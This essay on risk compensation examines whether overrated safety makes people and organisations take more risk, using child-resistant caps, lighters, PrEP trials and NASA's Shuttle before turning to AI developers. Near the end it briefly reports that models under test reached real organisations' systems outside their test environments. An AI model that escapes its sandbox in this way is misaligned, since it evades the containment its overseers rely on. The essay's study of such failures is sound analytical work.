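Better information can hurt outsiders if the developer is too pessimistic. Suppose the developer believes the risk is twice its true level and bears no penalty for harm to others. It then waits until the true chance of survival is 95 per cent before releasing the system. If someone shows it the correct figures when the chance is 92 per cent, it will release the system at once. It gains 0.2, but everyone else loses 2.4.

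## Do people who overrate their protection take more risk?

A full test of Trammell's model on real people would measure how much safer they think a safety measure has made them, how they change their behaviour, and how much harm follows. Few studies measure all three. The table shows what researchers measured in the main cases. Researchers need data on harm to tell whether a safety measure helped or backfired, because people who respond by taking more risk may offset only part of the measure's benefit.

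| Case | Belief about protection | Behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant medicine caps | Not measured | Caps left off bottles | Poisonings and deaths |
| Child-resistant lighters | Danger parents perceived, before and after | Parents' precautions | Injuries, from later national data |
| Helmets worn indoors | Not measured | Pumps in a balloon game | None possible |
| HIV-prevention pills | Which pill people thought they had | Sex without a condom | Syphilis and HIV |
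| Information about circumcision | Changed at random | Sexual behaviour | Not measured |

### Medicine caps

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. Viscusi found no downward shift in poisonings from the capped products, and he found that poisonings from related products without caps increased. The figures for analgesics (painkillers) come from Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints much of the conclusion of his 1984 paper. Poisonings rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. After allowing for higher sales, Viscusi attributed 47 per cent of the rise to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He estimated that the rule had led to 3,500 extra analgesic poisonings a year.

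Wichita Liberty describes these 3,500 poisonings as deaths, which cannot be right. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*, all the products that the packaging rules cover killed a total of 216 children under five in 1972.

In Viscusi's explanation, which he called the "lulling effect", parents thought the new bottles were childproof and so became careless with medicines in general. The official tests had never required a cap to keep out every child. Poisoning rates do not measure what parents believed, so Viscusi inferred their mistake from the size of the effect. He thought fully rational decisions were unlikely to produce such a large effect, but allowed that they could.

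A parent who judges everything correctly can produce the same pattern, which weakens that inference. Suppose locking all the medicines in one cupboard is a nuisance as bad as 5 points of harm a year. Without the lock, the expected harm is 4 points from aspirin and 3 from other medicines. With the lock it is zero. Locking prevents 7 points of harm for 5 points of nuisance, so the parent locks the cupboard. Safety caps then cut the harm from unlocked aspirin to 1 point. Locking would now prevent only 4 points of harm, so the parent stops. Expected harm rises from 0 to 4 points, and three quarters of it comes from medicines that have no safety cap. The parent is still better off, because 4 points of harm have replaced 5 points of nuisance.

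Viscusi himself pointed to this feature of precautions, which he called indivisibility. For example, a cupboard can't be locked against only some of its contents. He used the mistaken belief only to explain why the effect was so large.

A simpler explanation is that the caps were hard to open. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* attributes the failure partly to parents who left the caps off. A parent may do this out of false confidence, but one with sore hands may do it knowing that an open bottle is dangerous. The problem persists. *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs*, which deals with liquid laundry capsules, cites earlier findings that some users leave child-resistant packs open, deliberately or by accident. In these cases people have removed the protection, so the result doesn't show how they behave when they have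 it.

Whether the caps failed at all is also disputed. The US public health agency CDC reported that emergency visits by under-fives who had swallowed regulated products fell from 5.7 per 1,000 children in 1973 to 3.4 in 1978, while visits for unregulated products rose from 1.8 to 1.9. CDC said in another report that poison control centres had recorded a 65 per cent fall in young children's ingestions of aspirin and its substitutes, and that deaths had dropped from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978.

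In the emergency-visit figures, the rise for unregulated products offsets only about 4 per cent of the fall for regulated ones. Even the upward shift that Viscusi found in analgesic poisonings, a little under 0.2 per 1,000, would offset only about 8 per cent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the caps caused the fall. A rate already dropping by 10 per cent a year would have gone from 5.7 to 3.4 in five years without the caps. Viscusi looked for a break in the trend, which is a better test than comparing two years. Another possible cause was a limit of 36 tablets per package of children's aspirin, which took effect at almost the same time.

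Studies of deaths suggest that the caps save lives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), the CPSC researcher Gregory Rodgers credited the packaging with a 45 per cent fall in yearly child deaths from prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. The CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* puts the figure at about 700 when aspirin is included. Its estimate allows for changes in product use and for the general decline in accidental child deaths. The CPSC has a stake in the result because it enforces the packaging rules, but it corrected for the right things.

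Viscusi and the CPSC could both be right. The 2026 review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* describes child-resistant packaging as mainly a way of delaying a child until an adult steps in. A child interrupted after two tablets may still count as a poisoning case, but is much less likely to die than one who finishes the bottle. The review also reports that more than half of child poisonings involve packaging that meets the standard. This is weak evidence of how well the packaging works, because most dangerous medicines now come in it.

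Child-resistant caps probably saved lives. Viscusi's evidence that they did not reduce poisonings deserves some weight, but there is little evidence that a mistaken belief was the reason.

### Lighters

The lighter manufacturer BIC worried that child-resistant lighters might have the same effect as the caps, so it paid for a field test. In 1990, researchers placed lighters with a safety mechanism in 200 households with young children in New York, Chicago and Memphis. They questioned the parents before and after, and tested whether the children could work the lighters. After a demonstration, 38 per cent of the children could work an ordinary lighter, but only 5 per cent could work the new one.

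The danger the parents perceived from lighters fell by 38 per cent, and their concern with safety fell by 37 per cent. More than 80 per cent agreed that the new lighters would give them greater peace of mind and reduce the need to talk to their children about lighter safety. Forty-eight per cent thought that parents would take less care over where they put their lighters.

But Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, found no clear evidence that perceived risk fell too far. They used the link between perceived risk and precautions in their data to estimate how much less care parents would take, and concluded that the mechanism would prevent far more injuries than the reduced care would cause. They expected injuries to children to fall by 50 to 85 per cent.

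The field test shows how large the response would have to be to backfire. If 38 per cent of children can work the old lighter and 5 per cent the new one, children would have to get hold of lighters 7.6 times as often to succeed as many times as before. A parent who had left a lighter within reach once a month would have to do so about twice a week.

The parents also seem to have underestimated the protection. They thought the lighters 38 per cent less dangerous, or about 1.6 times as safe, whereas the children found them 7.6 times as hard to work. By the size criterion of the basic model, perceiving so much less protection than there is makes compensation weaker. The comparison is rough, because parents may have been thinking of fires started by older children or adults, which the mechanism does less to prevent, and a 38 per cent drop in a survey answer need not be a 38 per cent drop in a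 probability.

The US government required safety mechanisms on disposable lighters from July 1994. A design passed only if at least 85 per cent of the children under five who tried it could not operate it. The CPSC expected fire losses to fall by 70 per cent, but did not try to model how parents would respond.

Emergency-department records for 1990 to 2019 provide a check on that forecast. The raw injury rate for under-fives fell by 78 per cent after the rule, but some of the decline would have happened anyway, because Americans smoked less and had fewer lighters around. To account for this, a difference-in-differences analysis takes the change among young children and subtracts the change among adults, who lived through the same decline in smoking but should hardly have been affected by the rule.

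| Outcome | Estimated effect on under-fives | Estimated effect on ages 5–17 |
|---|---|---|
| All lighter injuries | −71% | −38% |
| Burns | −74% | −43% |
| Injuries leading to hospital admission | −85% | Too few cases to tell |
| Burns leading to hospital admission | −84% | Too few cases to tell |

These estimates rest on the assumption that, without the rule, injuries to children would have followed the same trend as injuries to adults. In the only four earlier years available to check this, 1990 to 1993, the injury rate more than tripled among under-fives but rose by only 38 per cent among adults. The difference is not statistically significant, but if the early 1990s were unusually bad years for small children, part of the later fall was a return to normal. Fire-department records give some independent support for the estimates. A comparison of 1985–1987 with 1997–1999, with older children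 as the reference group, found a 58 per cent fall among under-fives. That figure is probably too low, because the rule also helped the older children.

Emergency records also miss most of the worst cases. They contain only one death in thirty years, because deaths in house fires that children start with lighters are not usually recorded as lighter injuries. Still, the rule plainly did not backfire, even though parents had relaxed in the field test.

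Evans's *f* is 0 when people do not respond and −1 when they cancel the whole gain. If the actual gain was 71 per cent, *f* is roughly −0.2 using the 87 per cent from the field test as the engineering gain, and roughly 0 using the CPSC's forecast of 70 per cent. Either estimate could be wrong for reasons unrelated to parents. For example, the lighters sold may have been easier to light than the BIC prototype, since a design could pass the standard even if 15 per cent of the children tested could light it.

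### What the two cases have in common and what they don't

Together, the two cases suggest that whether a safety measure works depends on how large the perceived gain in safety is compared with the actual gain. For lighters, the actual gain was very large and beliefs changed moderately. If Viscusi is right about the caps, the actual gain was small or absent and beliefs changed a lot. People commonly and falsely called both products "childproof", so a misleading label does not by itself make a safety measure fail.

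But researchers measured belief only for the lighters. It would be circular to infer that parents overrated the caps from the fact that poisonings did not fall, and then use that inference to explain why poisonings did not fall.

The products also differed in ways unrelated to belief. A parent can leave a cap off a bottle, but the mechanism is part of the lighter. The cap rule covered some medicines but not others in the same cupboard, while the lighter rule covered about 98 per cent of the lighters consumers used. Even if parents became careless with all their lighters, a child would have found few unprotected ones. Any of these differences could explain why one rule seems to have worked better than the other, and two cases are too few to choose between the explanations.

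### A helmet that protects against nothing

An experiment can separate perceived protection from actual protection by giving people safety equipment that is useless for the task. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, did this at the University of Bath. They told 80 people they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. They randomly assigned about half to wear a non-working eye tracker mounted on a bicycle helmet, and the rest to wear one mounted on a baseball cap.

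The participants then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and added to their imaginary winnings. They could bank the money at any time, but if the balloon burst they lost what they had earned on it. Each person played 30 balloons. On those that did not burst, people in helmets pressed the button 40 times on average and people in caps 31 times. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about their appetite for thrills and new experiences, 23.2 against 18.8. Anxiety did not differ between the groups, so the helmets did not increase risk-taking by making people calmer.

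Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment is weaker evidence about mistaken beliefs than it may seem. They did not ask whether the helmet made participants feel safer, and participants had no sensible reason to think it would stop a balloon on a screen from bursting. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet primed participants, bringing the idea of protection to mind and making them bolder without their noticing. If so, the participants did not hold a false belief about their safety, and the model of perceived safety does not describe what happened.

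The sample was small, and the researchers measured risk-taking only once, while participants were wearing the headgear, so the helmet group may have contained more thrill-seekers by chance. The questionnaire result fits that possibility as well as it fits priming, because many people would expect a taste for thrills to be fairly stable.

Nor did the bolder players do worse. A balloon would burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. If every point was equally likely, a player who always stopped at 31 would earn about 23 units per balloon on average, and one who always stopped at 40 would earn about 27. The best place to stop is 64. Both groups were too cautious, and the helmets moved people towards the best strategy while raising the chance of a burst from 24 to 31 per cent. (These figures are approximate, because the reported averages leave out the balloons that burst.)

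Gamble and Walker describe an experiment by Fyhri and Phillips in which people rode bicycles downhill with and without a helmet. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more cautiously without one, but those who did not normally wear one did not speed up when they put one on. Gamble and Walker suggest that their own results differ because the cyclists knew they were comparing the two conditions and were doing something that a helmet makes safer. They may be right, but the cycling experiment tests much more directly whether protective equipment makes people reckless in the activity it is for. Its results give little reason to expect new helmet-wearers to ride faster. Neither experiment measured injuries, so neither is evidence about the net effect of helmets.

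### Pills that might be placebos

Trials of HIV prevention come closer to measuring an overestimate of protection. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. In placebo-controlled trials, some participants who receive a dummy pill believe they have the real one. They think they are safer, but the pill doesn't protect them, so no medical benefit offsets any extra risk they take as a result.

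The iPrEx trial enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women at 11 sites in six countries between 2007 and 2009. Compared with placebo, the drug reduced HIV infections by 44 per cent overall and by 92 per cent among participants with detectable levels of it in their blood. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) compared participants according to which pill they thought they were taking. After 12 weeks, 553 thought they had the drug, 223 thought they had the placebo and 1,429 did not know. The guesses were no better than chance, so about half of those who thought they had the drug were wrong.

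Participants who thought they had the drug did not take more risk. Among those who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, participants who thought they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report it later as those who thought they had the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). When people stopped taking the pills, those who had thought they were protected were no more likely than the others to return to safer sex. Syphilis rates, which do not rely on self-report, did not differ between the groups either.

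The HIV rates in the placebo arm matter most for the net effect. Participants who wrongly thought they had the drug caught HIV at 0.8 times the rate of those who correctly thought they had the placebo. For those who also thought the drug was highly effective, the ratio was 0.5. Both intervals are wide (0.4 to 1.8 and 0.1 to 1.7), so the data do not show that false confidence protects anyone, but they give no sign that it did harm either.

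A medicine that cuts the chance of infection by 44 per cent leaves 56 per cent of it, so people could have about 1.8 times as many risky encounters before the added risk cancelled the benefit. With a 92 per cent reduction, they could have 12.5 times as many. The confidence interval for the misinformed placebo group only just reaches 1.8. If people who take the drug respond to their belief in the same way, extra risk-taking looks unlikely to have outweighed the drug's benefit in iPrEx, and very unlikely among those who took their pills regularly.

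Marcus and colleagues could not assign beliefs at random, and the groups they compared already differed in how much risk they took. In the three months before the trial, participants who later thought they had the drug reported an average of 12.8 receptive partners, against 7.7 for those who later thought they had the placebo. Perhaps people who take more risk are more eager to believe that they are protected. A researcher who looked only at behaviour during the trial could have mistaken this earlier difference for risk compensation.

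The main measure was also crude. It recorded only whether someone had any receptive sex without a condom, so it could not detect an increase among the 60 per cent of participants who had reported some before the trial began. The number of partners, which does not have this problem, fell in both groups.

A more serious limit is that the beliefs were weak. Participants knew they might have a placebo, nobody yet knew whether the drug worked, and counsellors talked to them every month about reducing risk. Of those who thought they had the drug, only a third rated it as highly effective. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* points out that the standard comparisons in a placebo-controlled trial cannot detect risk compensation, because a placebo is meant to keep behaviour the same in both groups. Sorting people by what they believe, as Marcus and colleagues did, only partly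 solves this. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* similarly argues that people in the trials behind the drug's 2012 approval in the United States had little reason to change their behaviour, because they did not know whether they had PrEP or whether it worked.

Surveys that asked people to imagine an available drug had more worrying results. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* reports that up to 27 per cent of respondents in a French survey said they might stop using condoms if they could get PrEP, and 42 per cent said they might use them less. No trial had found such a change by then. People are bad at predicting their own behaviour, but the survey respondents were at least imagining a drug they could count on, so the trials do not rule out that they were right.

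*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes a study in which the participants knew they had the real drug. The researchers tested for traces of semen instead of relying on interviews, and found no increase in unprotected sex. They list four conditions for risk compensation: people must know about the measure, feel protected by it, have a motive to take more risk, and be free to do so. Most of the women thought that someone on PrEP had a low risk of HIV. But depending on the visit, only 43 to 78 per cent had taken all their pills in the previous week, so the women may not have felt protected themselves. Someone can overrate a medicine and still judge her own protection correctly if she knows she often forgets to take it.

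Risk compensation can also cause harm beyond HIV. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) note in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* that riskier sex can spread other sexually transmitted infections. If people stop using condoms because they trust the pill, HIV may fall while syphilis rises. Measuring only the effect on HIV would then overstate the pill's overall benefit.

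### Changing beliefs at random

The best way to avoid the problem in iPrEx is to change beliefs directly and at random. Researchers can do this with male circumcision, because it partly protects men against HIV and many men do not know this. The economists Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton studied about 1,200 circumcised and uncircumcised men in rural Malawi and told a random subset about the protection.

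A circumcised man who learns that circumcision is protective finds out that he is safer than he thought, while an uncircumcised man finds out that he is less safe than circumcised men. Risk compensation predicts that circumcised men will then take more risk and uncircumcised men less. Uncircumcised men who received the information did have safer sex, but circumcised men who received it did not have riskier sex.

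This is stronger evidence than a comparison of people who happen to hold different beliefs, although it concerns behaviour, not infections. Because the information was true, the trial shows what men do when they learn that they have some protection. A man who believed that circumcision made him immune might act differently. Trials of circumcision itself have had mixed results. Marcus and colleagues cite one in which the circumcised men had more partners than the control group, though both groups took less risk than before the trial. They also cite two others that found no difference.

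### When overrating a danger makes people careless

So far, a person who thinks the danger is greater has always been at least as careful. But someone who thinks the danger is so great that the harm is bound to happen anyway may be less careful, which economists call fatalism.

Take someone who has already been exposed to HIV ten times, or who cannot avoid ten exposures in the future. Let *p* be the chance of infection that this person attaches to each exposure. The perceived chance of escaping all ten is (1 − *p*)^10. One more exposure matters only if the first ten do no harm, so it adds

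*p* × (1 − *p*)^10

to the perceived chance of infection. The table shows the result for four beliefs.

| Perceived risk per exposure | Perceived chance of infection from the first ten | Added by one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 65% | 3.5 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 points |

Up to a perceived risk of about 9 per cent per exposure, people who think the risk is higher see more added danger in the next exposure. Above that, the effect reverses. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent sees half as much added danger in the next exposure as someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent, and so has less reason to use a condom.

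The effect of reassuring news therefore depends on what a person believed before. Suppose people learn that the true figure is 0.1 per cent. Someone who believed it was 10 per cent will see the added risk from one more exposure fall from 3.5 percentage points to 0.1, and will probably take more risk. Someone who believed it was 50 per cent will see the added risk double from 0.05 points to 0.1, and so has a reason to be more careful.

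The economist Jason Kerwin tested this in Malawi, where many people greatly overestimate how easily HIV spreads. He told people in randomly chosen villages the true, lower figure. On average they then had slightly more sex, as risk compensation predicts. But he estimated that about one in seven people were fatalistic, and this group, who had started with the highest estimates of the risk, had less sex after learning the true figure. The experiment measured sexual behaviour and not infections, so it supports risk compensation but doesn't show the effect on health.

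Trammell's developer would not become fatalistic in this way. Suppose it thinks that, whatever it does, it has only a 10 per cent chance of escaping a catastrophe from some other cause. Its expected utility becomes 0.1 × exp(−C/S) × (C + k). The 0.1 reduces expected utility by the same proportion at every C, so the best C is still S − k. The developer benefits from its system only if there is no catastrophe, so taking a given risk still reduces its expected utility by the same share as before.

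The person in the HIV example enjoys the benefit whether or not disaster follows, so the benefit no longer shrinks along with the extra danger. When disaster seems almost certain, the benefit keeps its full value, while the extra danger hardly matters. A developer could be in the same position if it collected most of its profits in the years before a catastrophe. It would then take more risk if it believed disaster was coming anyway, and safety work that convinced it otherwise could make it more careful.

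## Do organisations overrate their own safety work?

Trammell's developer is an organisation, and in organisations the people who do the safety work are rarely the ones who decide how boldly to use the result. A mistaken belief can explain an accident there only if the people in charge thought the risk was lower than it was, and this made them bolder than they would otherwise have been. NASA's Space Shuttle is an unusually good case for checking whether they underestimated the risk, because estimates from before the accidents survive and NASA later calculated what the risk had been. It is much harder to establish that the underestimate made them bolder.

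### What NASA thought the risk was

In January 1986, on the Space Shuttle programme's 25th flight, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the risk from within NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean one expected loss in about 300 years of daily launches.

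A NASA official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* recalled a higher official figure, 1 in 10,000. According to the newspaper, a study done for NASA just after the accident estimated the risk at 1 in 78.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. The table uses slightly different numbers from an internal NASA study, which Pearlman (2011) cites from a newspaper in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. The difference hardly matters beside an error of about 10,000-fold.

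| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | 1 in 100 |
| Study just after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
| 2011 estimate for the first 9 flights | 1 in 9 |
| 2011 estimate for the next 16 flights | 1 in 10 |
| 2011 estimate for the last flights | 1 in 90 |
| Actual record, 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

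The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate of the risk and 39 per cent by the engineers'. The 2011 retrospective estimates fit the early record less well, since they imply only a 7 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely. Either those crews were lucky or the estimates are somewhat too high.

John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. That is only partly true. Benjamin and his co-authors took the retrospective model and removed what NASA had learned from its two accidents, to see what a detailed assessment could have found in 1986. The actual risk before the Challenger flight was about five times what such an assessment would have shown. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, NASA could have arrived at roughly 1 in 50. A detailed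 assessment could therefore have removed a factor of 2,000 from NASA's underestimate, leaving a factor of five that nobody could have found at the time.

About 1 in 24 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two such rockets, so even if each failed only once in 100 flights, they would have destroyed about one flight in 50.

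### Did the managers believe their own figure?

Managers may not act on a number they publish to keep their funding. Feynman left open whether NASA wanted to assure the government of its success, or whether its managers sincerely believed the figure and had almost no communication with their engineers.

Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, gives reasons to suspect the first in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Jones describes an early study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid rocket boosters. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 instead, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. The Shuttle had weak political support, and NASA had promised cheap and frequent flights to win more. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*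 likewise says that NASA was presenting the Shuttle as a reusable airliner by the early 1970s, and that claiming high reliability helped to secure money for it.

There is also evidence that the managers were sincere. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, began by suspecting misconduct but concluded that the managers had made a mistake. They had followed NASA's own rules in accepting the fault that destroyed Challenger, and they still defended the decision after the accident. Managers seem to have thought the Shuttle was a good deal safer than it was, which is enough for the model to apply even if nobody at NASA really acted on the figure of 1 in 100,000.

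### How confidence grew without any gain in safety

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. They were not designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded them on several flights, and one ring had burned through a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep, so officials said the joint had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Although the bridge has not collapsed, it has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

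Officials also argued that earlier flights had survived with the same damage. Those flights were weak evidence of safety. Suppose a manager thinks the risk of losing a flight is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Twenty-four safe flights in a row would happen 79 per cent of the time at the higher risk and nearly always at the lower, so they should raise the manager's confidence in the lower figure only from 50 to 56 per cent. The burned rings were much better evidence, and they supported the higher figure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers commonly count a near-miss as a success and feel safer afterwards.

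NASA also loosened its standard for the shuttle's engines. The original rule let NASA use a part for only half as long as two samples had each run without failure. Inspectors then found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. By the logic of that rule, the limit should have been about half of that, but NASA set it at 1,375 seconds. When someone objected, they were told that one engine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

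Feynman found no sign that NASA overrated its safety work on the Shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. The same organisation could therefore badly overrate one part of its safety work while judging another part well.

According to Hamlin, the Shuttle's risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources. The Shuttle differs from most of the cases in the model because real safety work, S, stayed roughly constant while perceived safety rose. A developer in that position raises its capabilities without any new protection, so its chance of survival can only fall. It resembles a participant in the PrEP trials who becomes sure that a placebo is working, except that those participants did not take more risks.

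### Did the belief make NASA bolder?

NASA became bolder. It declared the Shuttle operational in July 1982, after four test flights. It flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990. A senator and a congressman flew as passengers, and Challenger carried a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. To lift heavier payloads, NASA also planned to run the engines at 109 per cent of rated power instead of 104, although material data suggested that turbine blades would then crack in about half the time.

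Whether that programme was reasonable depends almost entirely on the risk per flight. The table shows the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in a year.

| Flights a year | If managers were right (1 in 100,000) | If engineers were right (1 in 100) | On the 2011 estimate (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (flown in 1985) | 0.009% | 9% | 61% |
| 15 (scheduled for 1986) | 0.015% | 14% | 79% |
| 24 (projected for 1990) | 0.024% | 21% | 92% |

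By the engineers' figure, the bottom row would have meant losing a Shuttle about every four years, and NASA probably would not have proposed it to Congress with that figure attached.

The flight rate probably made each flight more dangerous as well. The basic model assumes that raising C doesn't change S, but at NASA it seems to have reduced S. The Rogers Commission found that the flight rate left fewer people and spare parts for each mission. Forecasts in January 1986 showed that later crews would have significantly less time to train than NASA wanted, and some contract workers were putting in 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the Challenger launch, fatigue contributed to a serious incident with liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another scheduled lift-off.

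But the Rogers Commission's explanation emphasises pressure more than belief. NASA had customers to satisfy, and it had sold the Shuttle as routine and economical, which required a high flight rate. If the Commission is right, the need for money may have produced both the low estimate and the crowded schedule, and the estimate may not have caused the schedule. NASA also took some risks for reasons other than confidence. Only the first four flights had ejection seats, and the Commission reports that NASA rejected later escape systems because they were costly, complex and of limited use.

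The basic model shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A developer chooses C = s(S) − k, where k is the value of abstaining. If a developer with S = 4 and k = 1 judges its safety correctly, it chooses C = 3 and its survival is 47 per cent. If it overrates its safety by one unit, it chooses C = 4 and its survival falls to 37 per cent. A developer that judges correctly but is under pressure that lowers k to 0 also chooses C = 4, with the same survival. An observer who sees only the choice and the accident rate can't tell the two cases apart.

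The night before the Challenger launch, engineers who thought the cold would make the seals more dangerous argued for a delay, and managers overruled them. The people who estimated the risk as higher gave more cautious advice, as we would expect if beliefs about risk affect decisions. But the managers were also under more schedule pressure, which may explain some of the difference. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion, as the Rogers Commission notes, so no one there had the managers' rank without their deadlines.

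After the official estimate of the risk had risen to around 1 in 100, NASA launched another 110 Shuttles over 25 years, and Jones says that it mostly reserved them for building the space station. That was between four and five launches a year, about half the 1985 rate and a fifth of the rate once projected. The model predicts roughly this response when a developer stops overestimating its safety, but a public disaster also changes budgets and politics, which may have contributed.

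Jones thinks that overconfidence did the most harm earlier, during the Shuttle's design. During the Apollo moon programme, a NASA analysis gave the mission less than a 5 per cent chance of success. The administrator feared that such numbers would harm the programme and stopped risk analysis. Apollo engineers nonetheless remained frightened, designed cautiously and lost nobody in space. That success seemed to prove that NASA could do without the analysis. The Shuttle's designers placed the crew beside the boosters instead of above them, and gave them no way to escape during launch. The comparison is suggestive, but Apollo also had a far larger budget, which would have made it safer whatever its engineers believed.

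### Careful organisations underrate risk too

NASA's managers overrated safety by ignoring evidence, but an organisation that uses all its evidence can still make the same mistake, because its analysts can add up only the dangers they know about. Benjamin and his co-authors compared the total early risk of several technologies with the part that came from known sources. The ratio was about 10 for early Soyuz-type rockets, which Soviet engineers built in a great hurry, and about 3 for the American Atlas rocket. It was close to 1 for Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket and replaced the parts that kept failing.

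They put the ratio for nuclear reactors at between 4 and 10, but the evidence is thinner here. An American study had predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, and the world had three in about 15,000. If the prediction had been correct, the chance of three or more would have been about 4 per cent, which is low but not negligible. The study was also about American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened in Ukraine and Japan.

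When risks are small, underestimating the risk by a factor of five is much the same as overestimating one's own safety work by a factor of five. If that factor stayed constant, the proportional response to new safety work would be about the same as with correct beliefs. For the Shuttle, it fell from about 5 before the 25th flight to about 3 before the 87th. An organisation that relied on careful assessments over that period would have seen its perceived safety grow more slowly than its actual safety, so the error would have weakened risk compensation. This is somewhat reassuring for organisations that do such assessments, but the managers' error had a different source.

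### Are AI developers holding anything back?

Developers can compensate for safety work only if safety concerns are holding them back. A reader of Trammell's post made this objection in 2024. He called the condition "meaningful restraint" and didn't think it held. Developers might instead go as fast as they could until they reached either disaster or success, in which case safety work would help without their offsetting the benefit. In the model's terms, they would already be at the ceiling on capabilities.

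Trammell largely agreed about 2024. The systems of the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear was not making developers build systems much less capable than they could. He expected this to change once developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and a large risk. Trammell acknowledged that both men were guessing.

Events in 2026 favour Trammell's forecast. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted some outside evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI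 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

A developer that shelves a nearly finished product over safety is below its ceiling, at least for a while, so the condition for risk compensation now holds. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI, after a further pause in September, would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That policy is sensible, but Trammell's developer follows the same rule, whether or not its confidence is justified.

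Disclosures by both companies that summer gave reason to doubt such confidence. Models under test had reached the systems of real organisations, which the tests were never meant to touch, so the developers had overestimated how secure their test environments were. This mistake probably made them bolder, since a developer runs a dangerous test only where it thinks the danger is contained, and Anthropic cut back its testing when it learned otherwise. But embarrassment or outside pressure could also explain the cutback, and neither company has said which tests it would have run had it known how insecure its environments were.

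No published study appears to measure risk compensation by AI developers. A researcher would need to know how safe a developer thought its system was before and after some piece of safety work, what it then deployed, and what it would have deployed without that work. Pauses provide limited evidence of the first two at most, and a researcher can't tell from them whether compensation is partial, full or more than full.

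### Racing and misjudging

Competition can wipe out the benefit of safety work even if every developer judges the risk correctly. Robert Trager and colleagues built a model of this, which the group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web app. In the model, each company trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company offer the same performance at less risk, but it also makes a faster, riskier system more attractive. A company that declines the riskier system may lose to a competitor that chooses it, and in some cases the whole safety gain disappears.

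Total risk is less likely to rise in this race model. A rise requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins, a combination Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely in practice. In Trammell's model, a safety improvement can backfire even with a single developer, as long as k is positive and there is plenty of room below the ceiling. In both models, a small safety improvement is most certain to help when companies are so reckless that they already run at the limit of performance.

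In Trammell's formula, the fear of losing to a rival has the same effect as a lower k, which raises the same difficulty as the NASA case. If a company releases a risky model in a crowded market, outsiders cannot tell from the release alone whether the company overrated its safeguards or knew the risk and felt it had no choice.

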